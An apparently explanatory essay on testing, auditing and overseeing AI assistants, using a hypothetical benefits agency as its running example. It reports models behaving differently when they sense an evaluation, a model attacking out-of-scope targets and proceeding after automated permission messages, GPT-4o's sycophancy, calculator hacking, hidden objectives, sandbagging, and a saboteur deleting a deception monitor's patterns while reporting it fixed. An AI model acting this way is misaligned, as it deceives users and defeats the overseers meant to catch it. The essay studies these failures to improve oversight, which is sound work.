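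Testers often look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research ran such a test on Astra, OpenAI's leading model. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

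Counting such mentions probably understates the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between tests and real use, but that in more than 93.9% of samples the models' written output showed no sign of awareness. Anthropic likewise reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always put its awareness into words.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of the task, and its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be fake. AISI could not establish whether Astra would have done the same to real targets. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

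Adding more test questions does not correct for any of this. If the assistant takes more care with questions that look like a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests, and its failure rate with claimants may be higher.

### A quality that no test scored

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

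Those checks included automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing that group's ratings and habits with those of other users.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

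OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk of GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had become a test that a new version had to pass.

The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it seemed, because both relied on the same kind of user ratings. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter, and their ratings in the test will favour the flattering version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

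OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Afterwards, the company committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release. It would do so based on human impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to run a trial phase in some cases, with volunteer users giving direct feedback.

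### Would more human review have helped?

People noticed something that no test measured. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake to be trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over those people's judgment.

But the users in the A/B test were people too, and more of their ratings would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Human review helped only where the reviewers had a standard other than their own enjoyment. The users judged whether they liked an answer, while the expert testers knew how OpenAI wanted its model to behave and could check its answers against that.

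For review to prevent harm, the testers' doubts also had to affect the release. The fault reached people and some of them partly recognised it, but nobody corrected it before launch, so in the agency's terms the probability that review would prevent harm was zero. Hiring more testers would not have raised that probability, but a rule requiring somebody to investigate testers' doubts before release might have.

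Blocking a release whenever a tester has doubts would go too far. According to the newsletter Interconnects, models that seem strange are common in AI development, it is hard to say what is wrong with them, and OpenAI was weighing its testers' impressions against something like hundreds of other signals. OpenAI's account covers only one release, so it doesn't show how often the testers raise false alarms. If they also felt uneasy about many good updates, blocking every one would hold back those improvements, and their colleagues would soon stop listening. A less disruptive response would have been to wait a few days, read a sample of the new version's answers to look for whatever troubled the testers, and write a test for it.

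The fault also showed up in ordinary conversations, which gave the testers an advantage that reviewers often lack. If it had affected one conversation in 10,000, a tester who held 300 conversations would have had about a 3% chance of seeing it. People can notice faults that no rubric covers, but finding rare ones usually requires a deliberate search.

### Learning from real use

An agency that cannot think of every question to test can reuse questions that people have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Staff take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. One set of models searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another estimates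 how common each known kind will be after release.

Replaying recent conversations as tests makes the questions representative of recent use and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that replayed conversations brought evaluation awareness much closer to its level in real traffic than traditional tests did.

A study of about 1.3 million conversations checked predictions from replays against real use of four GPT-5 models. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

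That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates were about as good a prediction as the replays. The replays did better when rates changed, which is when an organisation most needs a warning. But they badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a form of cheating on tasks, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the live system, such as the behaviour of the model's software tools.

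Replaying conversations can also reveal problems that nobody has named. Searching the replays would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, although Williams and colleagues established this only afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, that threshold corresponds to finding no cases in about 100,000 conversations. OpenAI therefore still recommends traditional tests for severe dangers that are too rare to appear in a sample of traffic.

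The benefits agency could replay last week's conversations before each update. An organisation with no users yet could start with public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but still informative predictions in OpenAI's tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests this for outside researchers, who cannot access a company's private records. Neither source will contain questions about a benefit that does not exist yet.

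After release, staff can look for faults in conversations that seem to have gone badly. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that the user became less happy, and then examine whether ChatGPT caused it. The selected conversations were about twice as likely as others to break the company's rules for how its models should behave. A reviewer can therefore find about twice as many violations in the same time, but if 1% of ordinary conversations break the rules, about 98% of the selected ones won't.

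The method is also weakest against flattery, the fault that GPT-4o had, because flattered users do not become unhappy. A claimant who believes a wrong answer does not become unhappy either. Some of the conversations that people read should therefore be chosen at random.

### Recognising an unfamiliar question

Sampling finds faults after claimants have encountered them. As part of output review, the agency could try to recognise unfamiliar questions as they arrive and have the assistant decline them or pass them to a caseworker. Software might compare each new question with the tested ones and flag it if it resembles none of them.

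Doshi-Velez and Glassman consider such flags workable for an image classifier, where developers know what the images should look like. For a language model, it is much less clear which inputs should be flagged. A question about housing support may use familiar words but depend on a rule that changed yesterday, while an oddly phrased question may be easy to answer.

Even a fairly good detector would create a lot of checking for caseworkers. Suppose it flags 80% of the 2,000 daily questions about the new benefit and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000. It would pass on 1,600 unfamiliar questions and 4,900 familiar ones. Caseworkers would need 325 hours a day to check these 6,500 conversations, the work of about 41 people. If the assistant gets a fifth of the unfamiliar questions wrong, the flagged conversations would contain 320 of those errors, about one in every 20 conversations checked.

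If the assistant instead declined all 6,500 questions, about 19 people would lose a correct answer for every error it avoided. This could be worthwhile when the question concerns an eviction next week, but not when a claimant wants to know which form to send. The agency could do better by sending every question that names the new benefit to a caseworker until staff have tested the assistant on it. This works only for gaps in testing that staff know about.

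Some organisations may prefer to let the model decide when to ask for help. In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of cases. But in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases its reasoning shows that it recognised the messages as automated. The exercises simulated an unusual task, so the percentages may not apply to a benefits assistant. But the exercises do show that asking for permission is a safeguard only if a person is there to reply and the software holds the action until they do.

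Doshi-Velez and Glassman would have users do much of the checking, because users know best what they need. They compare this to an email program that labels a message as possible spam and leaves the decision to the reader. For a language model, the software might show what a summary left out, so that a clinician could spot a missing drug interaction. This suits people who can judge the answer, but claimants ask the benefits assistant about the rules because they don't know them, so most could not recognize a wrong income limit.

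### Releasing in stages

An organisation can limit the harm from untested questions by giving a new version to a few users first. Suppose the agency sends 1,000 conversations a day, 1% of its traffic, to the new assistant. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once within three days. About three claimants would encounter it in that time, compared with 300 under a full release. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would take 30 days to reach the same chance of appearing.

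These figures assume that staff read every conversation in the trial, which takes 50 hours a day, and recognise the fault. If staff don't read the conversations, a small release still exposes fewer people, but staff may learn nothing from it before they extend the release to everyone.

OpenAI first released its GPT-4o update to a small group in an A/B test, for example, but staff judged the test by ratings that rewarded the fault. OpenAI then extended the update to everyone within two days and recognised the problem over the following weekend, from early usage, users' feedback and internal signals. The volunteer phase it later planned could work better, because volunteers can explain in words what bothers them.

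By 2026, OpenAI's releases had more stages. Astra first went through a period of restricted use inside the company, where monitoring software alerted people who could stop the model's work. In September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, some organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow over the next few days. A few days can be enough to notice a fault that appears in many conversations, but is too short to show whether people come to rely on a model's approval over months of use.

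## Who finds the failures nobody thought to test for?

Trial releases and samples of traffic reveal a failure only after a user has encountered it. In an audit, a person or a model actively searches for failures, working without a fixed list of questions and following up anything odd in the audited model's behaviour. This is system evaluation, because it ends in a judgement about the audited model as a whole.

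Researchers measure how good auditors are by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is can find it. This shows how often auditors miss faults and, if some models have no planted fault, how often auditors raise false alarms. Anthropic's testers faced a similar test when a dangerous command appeared among their permission requests.

### Human auditors

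Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind exercise from March 2025 in which four teams of researchers investigated the same model. The model's hidden objective was to please reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their supposed mistakes. For example, it acted as though graders gave high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. An auditor might notice chocolate in a sushi recipe, ask why, and be told by the model that it adds depth of flavour. To succeed, a team had to trace such quirks to their common cause and list all 52 supposed mistakes.

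Three teams succeeded. In the fastest, one researcher took only 90 minutes to find the crucial evidence, a small set of documents in the model's training data that described the graders' mistakes. The team that failed was the only one without access to that data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and training data may contain no such documents about real faults. But an organisation that rents its model from a developer, as the benefits agency probably would, usually can't read the training data, so its auditors would have the same disadvantage as the team that failed.

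People can also do much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that a human team with 160 person-hours to look for concealed abilities classified only one of five models correctly, and wrongly judged all three benign models to be hiding abilities.

### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model for unwanted behaviour by devising its own tests. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced one that anyone can download. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

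A researcher starts with a hypothesis, for instance that a model endorses bad ideas when the user claims to be an expert. The researcher turns this into a *seed instruction*, usually a few sentences that describe a scenario and what to try. The agent then builds the scenario by writing the standing instructions for the model under study, playing the user and making up the results of any software the model tries to use. If the model refuses a request, the agent can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

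A judge model reads each finished transcript, picks out the important passages, writes a summary and scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceived the user or whether the transcript needs attention. Researchers sort the transcripts by score, read the most interesting ones and revise their seeds.

At the benefits agency, a seed might tell the agent to play a claimant who has lost her housing support and is thinking about appealing, and to see whether the assistant talks her out of it. The agent could hold 200 versions of that conversation overnight, with claimants of different ages, moods and levels of English. These conversations could reveal whether the assistant starts to discourage claimants only after several exchanges, which a list of single questions would miss.

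But somebody at the agency has to think of appeals first. Anthropic found that models were not particularly good at inventing test strategies from scratch, though they could turn one seed into many variants. Early versions of the agent also asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios and gave up after one refusal. Its judge has the usual weaknesses of LLM judges, so its scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measurements.

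### Agents working alone

In July 2025, Anthropic gave an investigator agent the same puzzle as the four human teams. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It solved the puzzle in 13% of runs. One weakness was that it tended to fixate on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings automatically, the success rate rose to 42%.

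Three of the four human teams succeeded, a higher rate than the pooled agents' 42%. But with so few teams, the true human success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, a range that includes the pooled agents' rate. Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agent, which may have improved the agent's score.

Another agent in the same project did far better at a narrower job. Researchers told it which behaviour to look for, and in 88% of runs it built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The two agents worked on different models, but the gap suggests that the hard part of an audit is working out what to look for.

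*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as always flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only Anthropic's own researchers. The models usually denied these behaviours. The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

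With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another model write many varied text fragments for the audited model to continue, and raised success to 58.0%. On the 14 hardest models, though, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. The results don't measure false alarms, because every model had a fault and the agent had ten guesses.

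The agents often had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Summaries of one model's conversations described its enthusiasm growing with every message. This was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

More evidence could make an agent worse. When the researchers gave it summaries of Petri's conversations with the model, its overall success fell to 30.9%. It found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. After reading the summaries, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used them to follow up ideas from the summaries. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern dramatic situations, such as opportunities for sabotage, so the summaries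 steered the agent towards faults the model did not have.

Even so, an agent of middling skill can repeat an audit far more often than people can. *AuditBench* required 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or more than 11,600 in all. Few organisations could find enough expert auditors for that, and a person who has learned the answer for one model can't investigate it again without that knowledge. An agent can start afresh every time, so researchers can change one tool and measure the difference. The agency could likewise repeat its audit after every update to its assistant.

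### A person and an agent together

Anthropic's 2025 project also included a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, a forerunner of Petri. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so the result reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer.

A later audit makes it possible to separate their contributions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The researchers prepared three versions of Claude that sabotaged work for Anthropic and two benign versions. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning the researchers had not trained them to hide from an audit.

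Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the study who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which. That was less than four seconds per transcript, so he concentrated on those with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

In one of the transcripts, the simulated user asks a model to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for signs of deception. The model deletes the patterns the program searches for, which leaves the program unable to detect anything, and reports that the service is fixed.

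Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and said he "would try hard to block broad deployment". He put it below 50% for each benign model, which did not rule out sabotage. One benign model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and he would have investigated further in a real audit.

The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. For the other two, the summary did not mention the sabotage, and the averages looked much like those of the benign models. The agent had found the evidence, and the judge's notes on individual transcripts almost always described it correctly, but the software dropped it when condensing thousands of transcripts into one report.

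An average can hide sabotage. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 transcripts of a benign but erratic model from 1 to 10, and the average is 1.5. A sabotaging model behaves the same way except in 20 of its 2,000 transcripts, which each score 10, so its average is 1.585. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Anyone who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts will probably see the sabotage within minutes.

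Human reading mattered partly because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores would have exposed every saboteur.

Three out of three is also a small sample. An auditor who misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Bowman also knew he was looking for sabotage, which the judge already scored. The audit therefore shows that a person can recover evidence that a summary has lost, but it is weaker evidence that a person can find a kind of failure nobody had in mind. The closest it came to testing this was a catch-all score for bizarre behaviour, which led Bowman to many of the incriminating transcripts.

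Reading transcripts would help much less against a saboteur whose every mistake looked honest. If a normal model's code failed 10% of the time and a saboteur's 12%, an auditor would need about 3,800 tasks from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents carry out this kind of investigation effectively. They also did not test saboteurs that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over.

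### What planted faults can prove

Critics object that "model organisms", which are models researchers have given a fault in order to study it, may be unlike models that developed a fault by accident. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, supports this objection. Most of the model organisms it tested, including some from *AuditBench*, had less consistent preferences than the models they were made from and followed instructions less well.

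Some models' outputs also contained clues to their faults. In one group of *AuditBench* models, 15.2% of 18,584 outputs mentioned the fictional AI system or company that the researchers had invented for the models to represent. When Arcadia Alignment asked the flattering model what had inspired an author to write a book, the model credited the fictional system's habit of offering personal praise. An auditor could find such a fault by chance, without much skill, but shouldn't expect a natural fault to be this obvious.

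One of the *AuditBench* researchers replied that the benchmark's main results came from a different, larger model. Another commenter argued that some of the decline was to be expected in models designed to behave oddly, but agreed that the planted quirks were too conspicuous for a test of auditors. A third reported that a tool which exploits such leaks found the planted behaviour 73% of the time on average, more than any tool in the original study. The same commenter warned that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, so the benchmark may reward tools that would fail on the models where they are most needed.

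The objection is strong enough that neither 58% nor 7 in 10 can be used as the share of natural faults an audit will find. It is harder to say whether the true share is higher or lower. The leaks make planted faults easier to find, but *AuditBench* models also deny their behaviour, which makes the faults harder to find. The flattering version of GPT-4o did not conceal its flattery.

Auditing agents have also found faults that nobody planted. The red-teaming agent found that Claude Opus 4 could drift into effusive gratitude and quasi-spiritual language in very long conversations. In tests with Petri, models tried to report their simulated employers for wrongdoing, even for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets. Researchers read one model's transcripts, identified four factors that might explain its reports, and tested each with controlled variations.

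Such discoveries show that the agents are useful outside staged tests, but they don't show what share of faults the agents miss, because nobody knows how many natural faults remain. Planting faults is still the most direct way to measure that share. Tests with planted faults are most informative as a minimum requirement, since an auditor who can't find an obvious planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one.

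### Outside researchers and users

A developer's own auditors may share its assumptions about what could go wrong. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. An agent held thousands of simulated conversations, and people reviewed the results. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues argue that no single research team can explore every useful idea for a test.

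GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected. All the models from both companies, except OpenAI's o3, were sycophantic to some degree. When a simulated user expressed apparently delusional beliefs, a model typically pushed back and suggested getting help, then became encouraging a few messages later, so it would have passed a test that scored only the first reply.

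Anthropic also learned about limitations in its own models from the exchange. But outsiders usually see less than insiders. Anthropic's team could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and the two companies had to relax some safety filters for each other to run the tests, which is help that independent researchers can't count on.

External evaluators can at least use the same tools as developers. AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri, and its Red Team now develops the tool with an outside organisation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 ready-made seeds.

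Two separate audits can be used to estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 10 faults in a model and another finds 8, of which 4 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults. If it also found 40% of all the faults, there are about 20, of which the two teams together have found 14 and missed about 6. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy faults, which is likely if they use the same agent and seeds.

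Users see far more of a model's behaviour than any auditor, and their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Users are less dependable when a fault is rare or hard to recognise. If a dangerous mistake affects one in 10,000 of the benefits agency's conversations, about 300 claimants will receive it in a month. If one in 100 of them complains, the agency gets three complaints, probably handled by three different people who each assume theirs is an isolated mistake.

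A complaint is more useful for starting an investigation than for measuring how common a fault is. A caseworker who reads one of the three complaints could turn it into a seed, and the agent could try hundreds of variations to see when the mistake recurs. The claimant and the caseworker would supply the hypothesis, which agents find hard to form.

### Will people keep their advantage?

In these studies, people contributed ideas about what to look for and judgement about which evidence mattered. Their advantage in judging evidence is unlikely to last. Much of Bowman's contribution in January came from opening the highest-scoring transcripts, and software could list those at the top of every report. Deciding that a few shocking transcripts outweigh an ordinary average takes more judgement, but nothing in the study suggests that a better model couldn't do it.

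People's advantage in forming hypotheses may last longer, though the evidence for it is thin. Only the March 2025 puzzle gave people and agents the same open-ended task, and both that comparison and *AuditBench* used models that are now well behind the best. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that AI agents could devise training that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure. Public benchmarks already measured those failures, so the agents had a score to improve. Anthropic's account of the work cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. As models get better at correcting the failures that benchmarks measure, more of the remaining risk will come from failures that no benchmark covers.

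An organisation can check whether its auditors still add anything by planting faults, recording the agent's conclusions before an auditor opens the transcripts, and comparing how many faults the agent finds alone with how many the two find together. If the agent finds as many alone, the auditors' time would be better spent talking to caseworkers and users, and writing seeds about whatever worries them.

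## Which decisions should stay with people?

An audit can show how the benefits agency's assistant fails, but the agency still has to choose what the assistant may do. So far, the assistant has only answered questions. Suppose the agency now wants it to decide housing support claims too, but has too few caseworkers to check every decision. Most proposals for dividing the work concern output review, meaning who should decide or check a single case. The proposal that people write criteria for machines to apply mainly concerns system evaluation.

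### Four proposals

Many governments hold that a person should decide every case that seriously affects someone, or at least have the final say. According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed a right of this kind, covering decisions such as court rulings and eligibility for housing loans. Supporters appeal to human rights and dignity, and argue that officials should respond to each person's circumstances, which no rule can fully anticipate.

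Under a more selective proposal, software handles routine cases and people decide on plans, exceptions and steps that can't be undone. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand and the EDPS's advice to send people only the unclear cases are both close to this proposal. The argument is that people have limited attention and use it best on large, infrequent decisions, such as those about whole plans, which Claude Code's users often reject.

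Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain and that a model only check whether each answer contains it. In Dietz's view, people asked to correct a machine's verdicts tend to agree with them, while people who score long answers unaided get tired and inconsistent.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues against relying on people to review individual outputs. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify publicly its choice to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, and get that choice approved, before using it.

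### What accuracy alone recommends

If the only aim is to make fewer mistakes, people should keep the decisions they make better than machines do. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) argues that where machines do better on the dimensions that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to a worse decision by a human. It also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who asks whether a machine's flaws are easier to find and fix than a person's. Sometimes they are. The agency can correct an outdated income limit in its assistant in an afternoon, but might need months to retrain hundreds of caseworkers.

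When a machine makes the decision and a person could check it, a simple calculation shows whether the check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the decision is wrong, *d* the probability that the reviewer detects an error, *L* the loss an error causes and *c* the cost of the review. On accuracy grounds, a person should review the case when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the assistant gets 0.1% of claims wrong, each mistake costs 5,000 euros, and three minutes of a caseworker's time costs one euro. Without review, the expected loss is five euros per claim. How much of that a reviewer prevents depends on the detection rate:

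| Errors the reviewer detects | Loss prevented per claim | Net of the review's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.25 | −€0.75 |
| 13.6% | €0.68 | −€0.32 |
| 20% | €1.00 | €0.00 |
| 60% | €3.00 | +€2.00 |

The claims, the assistant and the price of a check are the same in every row, so whether the review is worth doing depends on its quality. If the agency's reviewers performed at the 13.6% rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, the agency would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

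The formula also explains the appeal of selective review. Exceptions have a higher error rate (*p*), irreversible steps have a higher loss per error (*L*), and people seem to have a higher detection rate (*d*) when they judge whole plans. If the agency could select claims with a 1% error rate, even a reviewer who detected only 13.6% of the errors would prevent an average loss of €6.80 per claim.

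However, the formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do. If caseworkers detect 60% of errors but also overturn 1% of correct decisions, and each wrongly overturned decision costs 200 euros, the loss is about two euros per claim, which cancels the net gain. The formula also assumes that somebody corrects a detected error in time.

The formula also treats each claim separately, although a longer queue can lower the detection rate for every claim. Caseworkers who detect 60% of errors among 50 claims a day might detect only 10% among 500, and each review would then cost more than it saved. The formula can also undervalue a review. A caseworker who finds an outdated income limit in one claim lets the agency correct thousands of others.

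The inputs are uncertain as well, especially an error rate as low as 0.1%. Measuring a loss in euros also doesn't account for who bears it, since losing 5,000 euros may inconvenience one household and cause another to lose its home.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

More fundamentally, the formula counts only errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists the roles that a person in an automated process might play. Some concern performance, such as correcting mistakes and biases or taking over when the system breaks down. Others would still be needed even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any official: giving reasons for the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being accountable for the result. The test of meaningful oversight used so far, whether it would probably change the outcome of an error, does not cover the second group.

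One reason to keep a decision with people is that those affected want a hearing. A claimant may want to explain why her income rose for two months, and to know that somebody considered her explanation. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also raises a due process problem, because people often receive no notice of an automated decision and no real chance to challenge it.

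Giving reasons used to be some evidence that an official had thought about the case, but a language model can now write plausible reasons for almost any decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) examines whether it is legal and moral for referees in the US state of Nevada to produce justifications easily with generative AI, and discusses thinking as a duty that an official cannot delegate. If a caseworker signs a model's letter of reasons without weighing them herself, the claimant receives an explanation that nobody in the agency actually holds.

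Legitimacy is another reason to leave some decisions to people. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, defends judgement by people who could themselves be judged. A review of the paper in the law journal Jotwell argues that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to the laws they apply. A machine could not gain this standing by becoming more accurate. The argument is strongest for courts and weaker for routine administration, where few people would feel wronged by software that worked out their entitlement correctly.

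These reasons require more of a reviewer than accuracy does. A caseworker who approves a refusal in three seconds gives the claimant no hearing and has no reasons of her own, even if the refusal is correct. But not every case needs a person. A claimant who gets the support she asked for rarely needs a hearing, provided the agency won't later demand the money back. If the assistant processed 1,000 claims a day and proposed to refuse 200, spending half an hour with each of those 200 claimants would take 100 hours, a day's work for 12 or 13 people.

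It would be cheaper to let people appeal to a human after a refusal, as many laws do. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* objects that people with money and education are more likely to appeal, so uncorrected errors would fall on those who are already disadvantaged. Appeals are also a poor sample of the machine's mistakes, since people may appeal correct decisions and accept wrong ones. Holding a hearing before each refusal, without people having to request it, would meet much of this objection, though confident claimants would probably still present their cases better.

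### When the reviewer absorbs the blame

Accountability requires more than putting a caseworker's name on each decision, because the caseworker could end up in what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

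Elish's examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

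Green describes a later case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The vendors blamed the officers, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

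Operators are not always made scapegoats when a system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction and that the press coverage followed months of inquiry. Her article is more about public perceptions in the United States than legal liability. A few well-known accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they do show that naming a reviewer is not enough to make anyone accountable.

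The objection also applies to selective review, because people who handle only exceptions may be badly prepared for them. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they could have saved. Two of the three pilots had little experience flying less automated planes. Elish cites research showing that skills fade and awareness usually declines as automation increases. Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after concluding that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem".

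A benefits claim is much easier to hand over to a person than control of an aircraft. A pilot has minutes to respond, but a decision on a claim can wait while a caseworker spends an hour on the file and telephones the claimant. The loss of skill is harder to avoid. A caseworker who never sees ordinary claims may eventually struggle to say what is unusual about an exceptional one.

### Deciding whether to use the system at all

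Green objects to human oversight, by which he means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a decision. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that research gave little support to any of these approaches. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

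Green argues that the policies also do harm because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system seem safe to adopt. If an algorithm is so unreliable that people must often override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Even catching every inaccurate output would not fix a system that is unjust when it works correctly. For example, better facial recognition could worsen police surveillance that violates civil liberties.

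Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human review works. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would do the reviewing. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

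The report would start by ruling out uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. For the rest, Green bases the division of work on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
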